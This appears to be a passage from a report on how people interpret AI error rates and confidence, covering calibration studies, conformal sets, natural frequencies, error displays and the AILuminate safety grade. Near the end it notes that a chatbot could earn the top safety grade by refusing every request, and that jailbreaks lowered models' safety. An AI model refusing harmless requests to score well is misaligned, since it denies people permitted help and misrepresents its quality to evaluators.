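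The paper calls these labels "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many outputs together. Answers with a perfectly calibrated score of 90% are still wrong one time in ten. No real system's scores are as reliable as labels that never mislead, so 20 points is closer to an upper limit than to what a buyer should expect.

The study also measured automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Its index compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept their answer. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice had a high-confidence label and 0.14 when it had a low-confidence one. The paper reports the same two numbers for miscalibrated and calibrated advice, but this is not a separate finding, because the numbers come from the same puzzles and the paper classes wrong advice as miscalibrated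 when it has a high-confidence label.

People also rejected correct advice labelled low-confidence more often than they accepted it. The automation bias index was lowest for medium confidence, at 0.07, which is hard to explain by the labels alone. Some of these differences may come from the puzzles themselves, since everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order.

Real systems are more likely to be somewhat overconfident or underconfident across all their outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of this with 252 people recruited online, who judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%. Half the participants received no help in judging the scores. The other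 half learned at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and received feedback on ten practice photographs.

| Average score | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | | | |
| Recognised that scores were too low or too high | 29% | – | 26% |
| Adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| **Warning and feedback** | | | |
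| Recognised that scores were too low or too high | 76% | – | 74% |
| Adopted the AI's advice | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

A shift of ten points in either direction removed nearly half of the benefit. People working alone scored about 65% on these photographs, so a gain of 12 points brought them to roughly 77%, which was also higher than the AI's score. On this task, people and the AI made different enough mistakes for the advice to be worth considering.

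The warning made most people aware that the scores were wrong, but it also reduced their trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI adopted less bad advice but also less good advice, so their accuracy hardly changed. In this study, "well calibrated" means only that the average score matched the AI's accuracy, so the results are weak evidence about scores that separate right answers from wrong ones well.

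Longer practice may help when a warning does not. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants an AI's judgment about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence score. Participants said whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge whether the AI was right.

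| AI's scores | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with high scores for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low almost completely. With reversed scores, 44% never learned to use them. Li and Steyvers describe the correction with a formula:

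log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

How a person interprets an AI's stated confidence can be described by b, their general trust in the AI, and w, how strongly they respond to the score. Someone who took scores at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. On average, people began with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, though they varied widely. A person with those average values takes high scores nearly literally but gives low ones too much credit. They expect about 89% accuracy when the AI states 90% confidence, about 65% when it states 50%, and about 29% when it states 10%.

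The conditions for learning were unusually good, because the scores were informative enough for an ideal observer to be right 97% of the time and feedback followed every judgment. Many workplaces don't provide that feedback. Overseers who do learn the outcomes could record scores and results in a table like the one for the insurer's assistant, so that they could spot a consistent bias without relying on memory.

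The proposal to distort scores on purpose has some experimental support. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was. Inflated confidence can help when people ignore too much good advice. With the city photographs, it made people accept too much bad advice, so a developer would have to know in advance which mistake users would make.

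### Sets of possible answers

A system can show a set of plausible answers instead of one answer with a score. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Developers run the system on cases with known answers and record one minus the probability it gave the right answer. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, they sort these values from smallest to largest and use the 90th as the cut-off.

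At a cut-off of 0.85, the system shows every label with a probability above 15%. If it gives a scan 70% for haemorrhage, 20% for tumour and 10% for an imaging fault, the radiologist sees "haemorrhage or tumour". If it gives haemorrhage 95%, the radiologist sees only "haemorrhage". More labels indicate more doubt. The method works even if the original probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as the new cases resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

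Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets on 450 members of the public in three tasks: recognising objects glimpsed for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, and classifying names in a text. In each task, one group worked alone, one always saw the AI's top three labels, and one saw conformal sets that contained the right answer about as often as the top three did. People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups in all three tasks. In the emotion task, they scored 59.1%, against 55.4% for people with the top three labels. But the AI's first choice was right 67.2% of the time in that task, and it was also more accurate than people with conformal sets at classifying names.

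*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit in an online experiment with 600 people. On ordinary photographs, prediction sets helped people no more than the AI's top choice or top ten choices did, and sometimes less. Sets helped more, especially small ones, on images the researchers had degraded with blur, snow or frost, which were unlike the AI's training images.

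The results probably differ because the studies compared conformal sets with different alternatives. Zhang and colleagues showed the top choices with confidence scores, which were well calibrated for ordinary photographs but unreliable for degraded ones. Cresswell and colleagues showed their three labels without scores, so people could judge the AI's uncertainty only from the conformal sets. Sets therefore look most useful where scores are missing or unreliable.

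A set also leaves out information that a good score provides. The radiologist who sees "haemorrhage or tumour" does not learn that the AI gave haemorrhage more than three times the probability of tumour. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a decision maker to use a set, whereas they can put a calibrated probability directly into a cost-benefit calculation. Sets can also be too long to help. For nearly 5% of the ordinary photographs available to Zhang and colleagues, the set contained more than 100 labels.

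The promised rate is also an average, so like calibration, it can fail for a particular group of cases. Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for the cases with the largest sets, where people most need help. For some objects the AI recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people given sets tended to do worse than people working alone. A hospital that buys such a tool should ask how often the sets contain the right diagnosis for each scanner and patient group, and how many diagnoses they usually list.

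## Natural frequencies: how counting cases helps, and how much

The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is hard to work out from the fraud detector's error rates but easy to see in its table of counts. For thirty years, psychologists have tested whether people avoid base-rate neglect when they see error rates as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one starting group. Natural frequencies help, but about three in four people who receive them still get the answer wrong.

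### From percentages to a tree

Suppose the insurer knows that the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, and that about 1% of its claims are fraudulent. To turn these percentages into natural frequencies, an analyst picks a number of claims large enough to keep the counts whole, such as 10,000, and splits it twice. One percent of 10,000 is 100 fraudulent claims, which leaves 9,900 honest ones. The detector flags 90% of the 100 and 5% of the 9,900. The result is a frequency tree:

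- 10,000 claims
  - 100 fraudulent
    - **90 flagged**
    - 10 not flagged
  - 9,900 honest
    - **495 flagged**
    - 9,405 not flagged

A reader needs only the two numbers in bold to find the predictive value. The detector flags 90 + 495 = 585 claims, and 90 of them, or two in every 13, are fraudulent. Someone who starts from the percentages has to know Bayes' theorem and calculate (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99).

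Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, explains that the tree removes the formula's three multiplications. It also removes the decimals and the subtraction that gives 0.99. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, write that a reader of the tree can ignore the base rate, because the counts already include it. They imagine an experienced doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients, ten of them with a new disease. Eight of the ten had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. When another patient arrives with the symptom, the doctor needs to remember only the 8 and the 95.

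Someone still has to do the multiplications, but an analyst can do them once and give the finished tree to all the claims handlers. Rarer events need a larger starting group. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on a police watchlist, the tree could start with 100,000 people, so that ten of them are on the list.

### Counts that do not help

A vendor could also write that the detector flags "90 in 100 fraudulent claims and 5 in 100 honest ones". These are counts, but each comes from a separate group of 100, so they leave out the base rate. A reader who combines them as if they came from one sample of claims will conclude that 90 of 95 flags are right.

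Sirota and colleagues compared natural frequencies with counts rescaled to a common total in a medical screening problem, using equally clear wording for both. Of the people who received natural frequencies, 22.7% answered correctly, compared with 4.3% of those who received rescaled counts.

Real test results can mislead in the same way. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's definition of natural frequencies excludes counts from studies that fix the size of each group in advance, such as 100 patients and 100 healthy people. AI developers sometimes build test sets like this, as von Felten and colleagues did with equal numbers of patients for each disease. If a vendor tests the fraud detector on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, it can truthfully report 900 correct flags and 50 false ones. An insurer that takes these counts for natural frequencies will expect 95% of flags to be right, but on its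 own claims only 15% will be.

Restating a single rate as a count does little to help readers understand it. In 2011, a Cochrane review concluded that people understand natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that they are not the best format for describing a treatment's benefits and harms. Gigerenzer attributes the contradiction to different definitions of natural frequencies. The article had tested statements such as "20 in every 1,000 people who took the drug had diarrhoea", which save no calculation because the reader has no figures to combine. By the same reasoning, a developer who changes "5.8% of responses contain a major error" to "58 in 1,000 responses" doesn't make any calculation easier, although the new wording may stop readers from mistaking the figure for a share of claims.

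### How many people find the answer

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage analysed several thousand solutions from people who did not know Bayes' theorem. They accepted a solution only if the number was correct apart from rounding and the written working showed a valid method. When the problems used natural frequencies, up to 50% of solutions passed.

That was the best result, and the average over many studies is lower. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, why, and for whom are natural frequency formats most effective?*, set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments. In the full version of their meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Adding a diagram to the natural frequencies raised this to 47%.

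Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, investigated why most people still fail even when the problem is given in counts. They gave 180 German university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in counts, and asked them to write down their calculations. One problem was to find how likely a person with fresh needle marks is to be addicted to heroin, and the other was to find how likely a drunk driver is to cause an accident.

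Students solved 20% of the problems in percentages and 36% of those in counts. But in 49% of the problems that came as counts, they turned the counts back into percentages before calculating. They made the opposite change in only 18% of the problems that came as percentages. The method they chose mattered far more than the format they received:

| Format of the problem | Format of the student's calculation | Correct |
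|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues think that years of school lessons in probability had given the students a fixed habit of using probabilities, and that some may have doubted that counting was proper mathematics. This is plausible, but the students chose their own methods, and those who chose to count may already have been better at such problems. The students with the most mathematical training solved 50% of the problems, compared with 21% for the rest, but were no more likely to calculate with counts, which is evidence against that explanation.

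The habit cannot explain every failure either. Judging from the table, about three in ten of the wrong answers to problems given in counts came from students who had kept the counts. The researchers deliberately asked for a "proportion", while most experiments ask people to fill in "___ out of ___", so their question may have encouraged the switch. Nearly all the benefit came from the heroin problem, where counts raised the share of correct answers from 22% to 51%. In the drunk-driving problem, the share rose from 19% to 22%.

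Another obstacle is that readers must find the right two numbers and add them before they can answer. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015) describes research in which performance dropped sharply once a task took more than one step, even when every step was simple arithmetic.

### What counts as a right answer

The size of the benefit also depends on how researchers mark the answers. In 2009, Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger reported that about half of a sample of the general public, including older people and people who were poor with numbers, could interpret medical tests when given natural frequencies. The right answers were about 1.5% in a problem about Down's syndrome and 1% in one about diabetes, but the researchers accepted anything below 5%. Repeating the base rate of Down's syndrome, 15 in 10,000, would therefore have counted as a correct answer.

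Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (2016), repeated the study with 160 Americans recruited online and marked the answers in three ways:

| Answers accepted | Down's, counts | Down's, percentages | Diabetes, counts | Diabetes, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything below 5% | 62% | 15% | 60% | 17% |
| Within a tenth of the right value | 7% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
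| Exact value only | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The benefit almost disappeared under the stricter rules. Half the participants scored at least 10 out of 11 on a numeracy test, so they were not especially poor with numbers. Pighin and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which about half of doctors and other educated people reasoned correctly from natural frequencies, compared with at most a fifth of patients and health-service users.

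In a second experiment, with 104 people, Pighin and colleagues described a more accurate test for Down's syndrome. Of every 25 women with a positive result, 15 were carrying a child with the syndrome, so a positive result meant a 60% probability of the syndrome. Sixteen percent of people given counts and 6% of those given percentages gave that figure, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 20% of those given counts put the probability above one half, compared with 71% of those given percentages. The researchers concluded that natural frequencies can lead people to the less likely diagnosis.

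McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer replied in 2018 that scoring answers by which side of 50% they fall on counts well-known mistakes as correct. The details of the experiment support them. The test in the problem detected every affected pregnancy and wrongly flagged about one unaffected pregnancy in 1,000. In the percentage group, 43% either repeated the sensitivity or subtracted the false positive rate from it, which gives an answer of about 100%. Their answers fell on the correct side of 50%, although they had not understood the result. McDowell and colleagues also applied the 50% rule to 21 other problems, and in 19 of them it did not favour percentages. When they measured how far answers were from the right value, people given natural frequencies came closer.

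Measuring how far answers are from the correct one can also make natural frequencies look more helpful than they are. In the first of their seven experiments, Sirota and colleagues gave people a problem about a diabetes test for which the right answer was 1.9%. The typical answer was 53 percentage points off when the problem used percentages and about one point off when it used counts in the usual wording. Yet only 3.4% of the first group and 1.0% of the second had the right answer. Of the 84 people in the second group who answered between 1% and 2%, 70 had repeated the base rate, which happened to be close to the right answer.

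Counts seem to replace one mistake with another. In Pighin and colleagues' first experiment, 38% of people given percentages mistook the sensitivity for the predictive value in the Down's problem, and 23% did so in the diabetes problem. Among people given counts, only 5% and 2% did, but 28% gave the base rate as their answer in each problem. A claims handler who mistakes sensitivity for predictive value may refuse honest customers, while one who relies on the base rate may ignore flags worth investigating. The change is an improvement if handlers can refuse claims based on a flag, but less clearly so if a flag only starts an investigation.

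Pighin and colleagues also object that patients want to know about themselves, not about a group of similar people. This objection applies less to many overseers. A committee deciding whether to buy a fraud detector, for example, wants to know about a group of claims.

### Wording and skill with numbers

The seven experiments by Sirota and colleagues, with 4,909 adults in total, show how much the text around the numbers matters. The usual version of the Down's problem includes the sentence "12 of every 15 such women will have a positive result". The clearer version names each group in full and introduces the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", a cue to add the two numbers. Its question and answer also list the groups in the same order, with the affected women first and all the women who tested positive second.

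When problems gave figures as counts, between 1% and 4% of people solved them with the usual wording, hardly more than with percentages, and between 10% and 28% solved them with the clearer wording. In one experiment, 87% of participants solved an arithmetic problem, which suggests that most people's difficulty was working out which calculation to do.

The comparison between clearly worded counts and percentages slightly favors the counts, because the percentages kept their usual wording. But the earlier comparison with rescaled counts used clear wording on both sides, so wording cannot explain the whole benefit. An insurer could use the clearer wording: "The detector flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims. In addition to those 90, it flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims."

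Natural frequencies help some people much more than others. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports that when 342 college students were given problems in both formats, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes an experiment in which less numerate people succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were as clear as the researchers could make them. Counts alone may therefore be least useful to less numerate overseers, who need the most help.

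### Why counting helps

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer an evolutionary explanation as well as the argument about simpler sums. People and animals have always learned from cases met one at a time, whereas percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. The two researchers therefore expect the mind to handle counts better. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer contrast this account with a rival one, in which counts help by showing which groups are part of others. In the fraud tree, for example, the 90 flagged frauds are visibly part of the 585 flagged claims. On this view, any format that shows the nesting should work, but readers still have to think it through.

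The failure of rescaled counts does not settle the matter, because they are frequencies without the structure that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think the mind evolved to use. A better test keeps the structure and removes the frequencies, for example by saying that a claim has "100 chances in 10,000" of being fraudulent. Fenwick and colleagues report a training experiment that did this. Between 64% and 74% of trained students solved the problems afterwards and about 55% did a week later. The evidence favoured no difference between students who learned with chances and those who learned with frequencies.

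This supports the nested-groups account. So does the finding that numerate people benefit most, since an automatic, evolved ability should not depend much on mathematical skill. But both sides agree that people do better when the structure is visible and the calculation is short, so overseers can apply this whether or not evolution explains the effect.

Natural frequencies also help only with questions like the claims handler's. According to Fenwick and colleagues, percentages often worked better when people had to judge how common it is for two things to occur together, such as having breast cancer and testing positive. Several of the displays gave that percentage directly, while readers of the counts had to find the right numbers and combine them.

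### Short training

Professionals can learn to translate percentages into natural frequencies themselves. Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. He gave them the relevant figures as percentages, which imply a correct answer of about 9%. Sixty percent put the chance between 80% and 90%, and 19% put it at 1%. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) reports that 21% answered correctly. After one training session on the translation, 87% could find the correct answer.

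Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested a one-hour course on 577 medical students in Germany. The students learned to draw frequency trees and practised on real medical tests. Before and after the course, they solved two problems from outside medicine, one in percentages and one in natural frequencies:

| | Before training | After training |
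|---|---|---|
| Problem in percentages | 34% | 64% |
| Problem in natural frequencies | 68% | 89% |

Training and counts together worked better than either alone. But the two formats used different problems, so some of the gap between the rows may reflect differences in difficulty. The students were also given the same two problems again about an hour later, and the study had no untrained group to show how much they would have improved without training.

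Overseers need to remember the method well after they learn it. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which hardly anyone could solve such problems at the start. Training in frequency trees or grids raised the share of correct answers to between 75% and 90%, and the share was still high five weeks later. Training in Bayes' theorem raised it to about 60%, but it fell to about 20% over the same period. When the researchers offered a reward for good results, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70%, and some said they had practised in the meantime.

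In a similar experiment by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, medical students took a one-hour class. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned natural frequencies solved the problem, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. So natural frequencies are easier to remember, but more than half of the students taught to use them had lost the skill or never gained it.

The benefit of training depends on previous education. Fenwick and colleagues report that, among South Korean medical students, newcomers gained more from frequency trees, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with more practice in it. In a trial with 515 law and medical students, everyone who took a course improved, but students who had previously done well in mathematics improved more. An organisation that trains its overseers should therefore test them afterwards instead of assuming that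 an hour's class has made them equally capable.

### Using natural frequencies with AI systems

None of these experiments involved an AI system, and most used medical textbook problems. The arithmetic is the same for a fraud detector as for a mammogram, so natural frequencies should also help people who have to work out an AI system's predictive value. This may not lead overseers to better decisions, because those also depend on the case in front of them, their workload and their own view of the system.

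In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested counts as a way to show an AI system's confidence in single outputs. They asked 50 people without training in skin cancer, mostly young and well educated, to judge 15 pictures of moles, first alone and then with the AI's verdict, which was right for 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence score, one saw a raw percentage, one saw a calibrated percentage, and one saw the calibrated score as counts. At 72% confidence, for example, the last group read that the AI would label 72 of 100 similar pictures benign and be right about 51 of those.

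Only in the group with the sentence were people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was more confident. Yet they accepted wrong advice about as often as everyone else:

| Display | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|
| No confidence score | 8 of 18 decisions |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 |
| Counts | 12 of 21 |

With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference in these numbers. The more encouraging result is also hard to interpret, because the sentence uses the confidence score twice. Cao and colleagues took 72% of 100 and then 72% of 72, which gives about 51. At 95%, the same method gives 95 and 90. A reader who looks at the last number sees a rise from 51 to 90 when confidence rises only from 72% to 95%, so the display may have worked by exaggerating the difference. The sentence also describes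 the AI oddly, because the AI would give the same verdict on all pictures with the same score. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which confidence scores in frequency form helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make their decisions more accurate.

For judging a whole system, the main difficulty is the base rate. An analyst cannot draw the tree without one, and an insurer may know only roughly how much fraud it receives. It can then draw several trees. For 10,000 claims, they give:

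| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |

The insurer does not know exactly how useful a flag is, but under all three assumptions most flags are wrong, which is enough to rule out refusing claims automatically.

A finished tree can also hide that its base rate differs from the buyer's. If a vendor draws it for a customer with 10% fraud, 900 of 1,350 flags will be right. A reader who follows Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's advice and looks only at the flagged cases will not notice that the tree starts with 1,000 fraudulent claims instead of the buyer's 100. The buyer should therefore ask for the sensitivity and false positive rate, and redraw the tree with its own base rate. It should also ask how many cases the vendor tested, because an analyst can draw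 a tree of 10,000 claims from percentages measured on 200.

Once the detector is in use, the insurer can count cases, as the doctor without writing did. If its investigators check 200 flagged claims and find 31 frauds, they can estimate the predictive value without a formula or a separate base rate. If they repeat the count every few months, they will also see whether the value is changing.

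## Tables, diagrams, grades and analogies for explaining error rates

Natural frequencies help only if readers can find the right counts. Developers usually present those counts in a confusion matrix, which laypeople find hard to read. Researchers have tried to make error rates clearer with plainer labels, diagrams, summary grades and everyday analogies. The evidence is strongest for plainer labels.

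### Plainer words in the table

Shen and colleagues asked 102 crowd workers to answer questions from a standard confusion matrix showing how COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had performed. Almost all of them (98%) had trouble with terms such as "false positive", where "positive" could mean either the prediction or what the defendant went on to do. More than half (54%) were unsure which way to read the table, and 45% confused everyone labelled positive with the true positives alone.

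The terms may also have caused some of the other trouble, since everyone in the survey had to struggle with them. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 483 crowd workers who had never heard of confusion matrices. Each saw one of five displays of COMPAS results for two groups of defendants and answered eleven questions, with a bonus for right answers. One display was the standard table, and another was the same table with plain labels from the case, such as "labelled high risk" and "reoffended". The other three used the plain labels in a tree, a bar chart and a flow chart with arrows.

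| Average score | Finding a count (of 4) | Comparing groups and working out percentages (of 4) | Predicting for a new defendant (of 3) | Total (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Relabelled table | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Tree | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

New labels alone raised the average score by about one and a half questions, and people's rating of how easy the display was to understand from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. Of the three diagrams, only the flow chart raised the total score significantly above that for the relabelled table. This result is less secure than the one for labels, because it would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing three diagrams with the table. The flow chart and the bar chart also did not differ significantly,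 and participants rated none of the diagrams easier to understand than the relabelled table.

An insurer can apply the main finding in minutes by replacing "false positives" with "honest claims that the detector flagged". A flow chart could start with the 585 flagged claims, with one arrow to the 90 fraudulent claims and another to the 495 honest ones. Shen and colleagues also drew theirs from the prediction to the outcome, whereas a frequency tree starts with whether each claim is actually fraudulent.

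The experiment is a weak test of whether better displays reduce base-rate neglect. Only one of the eleven questions asked what share of the defendants labelled high risk did not reoffend, which is one minus the predictive value. All three prediction questions were about a defendant already known not to reoffend, so they tested the false positive rate. Someone could score well by finding and comparing numbers and still confuse the two rates at work.

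### Bars and icons

In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman designed a bar chart that uses position to separate the truth from the prediction. For the fraud detector, the chart would have one bar for fraudulent claims and one for honest claims. Both bars would cross a horizontal line, with flagged claims above it and unflagged claims below. The fraud bar would show 90 claims above the line and 10 below, and the honest bar would show 495 above and 9,405 below. A reader who compares the parts above the line can see that most flags are wrong.

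The researchers compared this chart with confusion matrices and with ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at each threshold. They watched 18 people work through 15 tasks. Six participants were machine learning practitioners, six were trained in mathematics and six had neither background. Only two people were in each combination of display and background, so the study can't establish which display is best, and the researchers say its results do not generalise. The study is more useful as a record of the mistakes people make when reading these displays.

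Twelve of the 18 participants, including some of the machine learning practitioners, struggled with terms such as "false negative". All but one of the people using confusion matrices mixed up false positives and false negatives. Some of those using ROC curves did not notice that the display lacked information essential to a task. People with neither background were overconfident with tables, but more aware of their uncertainty with bar charts or curves. One participant said "I hate looking at graphs" and then used the bar chart to answer every question about yes-or-no classification correctly.

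Rare events are difficult to draw this way. If the bar for 9,900 honest claims is 20 centimetres long, the 90 frauds the detector caught take up less than two millimetres. The insurer could leave out the unflagged claims, but then nobody would see the ten frauds the detector missed.

An icon array shows a quantity as a grid of small symbols, some in a different colour. In two experiments on health risks, *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (2025) found that people generally judged the difference between two values more accurately with icon arrays than with bar charts. For differences of 20 to 80 points between charts shown side by side, the average error was 5.5 points with icons and 6.0 with bars. When the chart showed the difference itself, the average error was 3.5 points with icons and 5.4 with bars. People with weaker numeracy and data skills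 made larger errors.

The experiments measured how precisely people read a quantity, but a claims handler's main problem is choosing the right quantity. An error of a few points hardly matters to a handler who might read 15% as 90%. A row of 13 icons headed "flagged claims", with two coloured for fraud, might help the handler choose correctly, mainly because of the heading.

### Labels for whole systems

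Other designers want to leave out most of the figures. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) notes that test results usually appear as leaderboards, aggregate scores or technical papers, which parents, doctors and policymakers are unlikely to consult. It proposes a label like the nutrition label on food, with links to the underlying evidence. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an existing label of this kind, AI Nutrition Facts, which covers topics such as the type of model, the use of data and human oversight, none of which tells a buyer how often the system is wrong.

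For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity, but some misunderstood parts of them. One software developer said that the label "helps me to land on a decision immediately". The interviews did not test whether decisions made this quickly were good. Eleven of the 16 had trained machine learning models and only one was a beginner, so the study is weak evidence about non-specialists.

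Fischer and colleagues report that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether labels increase trust in AI. Even a clear increase would not necessarily be good, because a label should lower trust in a poor system.

### One word for safety

The AILuminate benchmark gives a chatbot a single safety grade, from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks, developed it. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILUMINATE* that the grade is meant to help nontechnical people make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system.

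Testers send the chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical advice. A group of language models then judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The chatbot's score is the percentage of answers that do, and most grades depend on how this compares with the score of a reference system:

Relative score = chatbot's score / reference score

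To set the reference score, MLCommons finds the two safest systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters that anyone can download, and takes the worse of their two scores. If the reference system breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, the grades work out like this:

| Grade | Rule | Violations per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 0–10 |
| Very Good | Relative score of at most 0.5 | 11–100 |
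| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 101–299 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | 300–599 |
| Poor | 3 or more | 600 or more |

In this example, one "Very Good" chatbot could produce nine times as many harmful answers as another. A grade can also change while the chatbot stays the same. If the reference system improved from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that still scored 2% would fall from "Good" to "Fair". MLCommons wants its standard to rise over time, but a buyer who compares grades from different years could easily mistake a tougher standard for a worse product.

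Like the graders behind hallucination rates, these judges raise false alarms. They wrongly flag many acceptable answers because MLCommons designed them to miss as few harmful ones as possible. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has much less effect on the grades because the reference score has the same bias. However, dividing one inflated score by another does not remove the inflation. Suppose the judges catch every harmful answer but also flag 3% of acceptable ones:

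| True rate of harmful answers | Measured score | Relative score | Grade received | Grade deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.8 | Good | Very Good |
| 2% (reference) | 4.9% | 1.0 | Good | Good |
| 6% | 8.8% | 1.8 | Fair | Poor |

The bias moves every relative score closer to 1, so good and bad chatbots look more alike than they are. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error for one chatbot can span several grades.

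MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives the grades of 15 systems, most based on 2024 models since surpassed by newer ones. Four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Two models from the company Mistral appear twice, as "Fair" on their own and as "Good" with a filter on their output. A company that buys one of these models because of its "Good" grade but runs it without the filter is using a system graded "Fair".

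The grade also covers only single questions from users with little or moderate knowledge of how to misuse a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models had grades of "Good" or "Very Good", but that safety fell in every model tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. MLCommons is developing a separate benchmark for jailbreaks. As with some hallucination rates, a chatbot could get the best result by refusing every request. The benchmark's rules forbid developers from tuning a chatbot to refuse the tested topics, but the grade doesn't show how often the chatbot refuses harmless questions.

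Ghosh and colleagues list several of these misreadings as risks. Users may skip the disclaimers, misunderstand the benchmark's scope or fail to connect a grade with how a chatbot will behave in practice. People of different professions or cultures may also interpret the same grade differently. One remedy they list is to keep improving the disclaimers until users can state the benchmark's limitations themselves. Checking whether users can do this is a much better test of a label than asking whether they like it.

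Grades from different organisations can conflict because they measure different things. Mistral's filtered models were rated "Good" on AILuminate, but the company received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the index grades companies on governance and transparency as well as technical risk, and that it does not certify how safely any one model performs. A procurement officer choosing a chatbot might want both grades, since neither can substitute for the other.

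### Analogies and decisions

An analogy keeps the original figure and compares it with something familiar. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested analogies with 281 people recruited online, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. Participants made each decision alone, saw an AI's verdict and then decided again. One group saw only the verdict. Another also read that the AI was 75% accurate. The last group read the same figure and an analogy, which said the AI was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

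The AI was right on seven of the ten loans. People who saw only its verdict got 54% of their final decisions right, compared with 55% for those who also saw the accuracy figure and 48% for those who saw an analogy. The drop with analogies was statistically significant, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they followed the AI.

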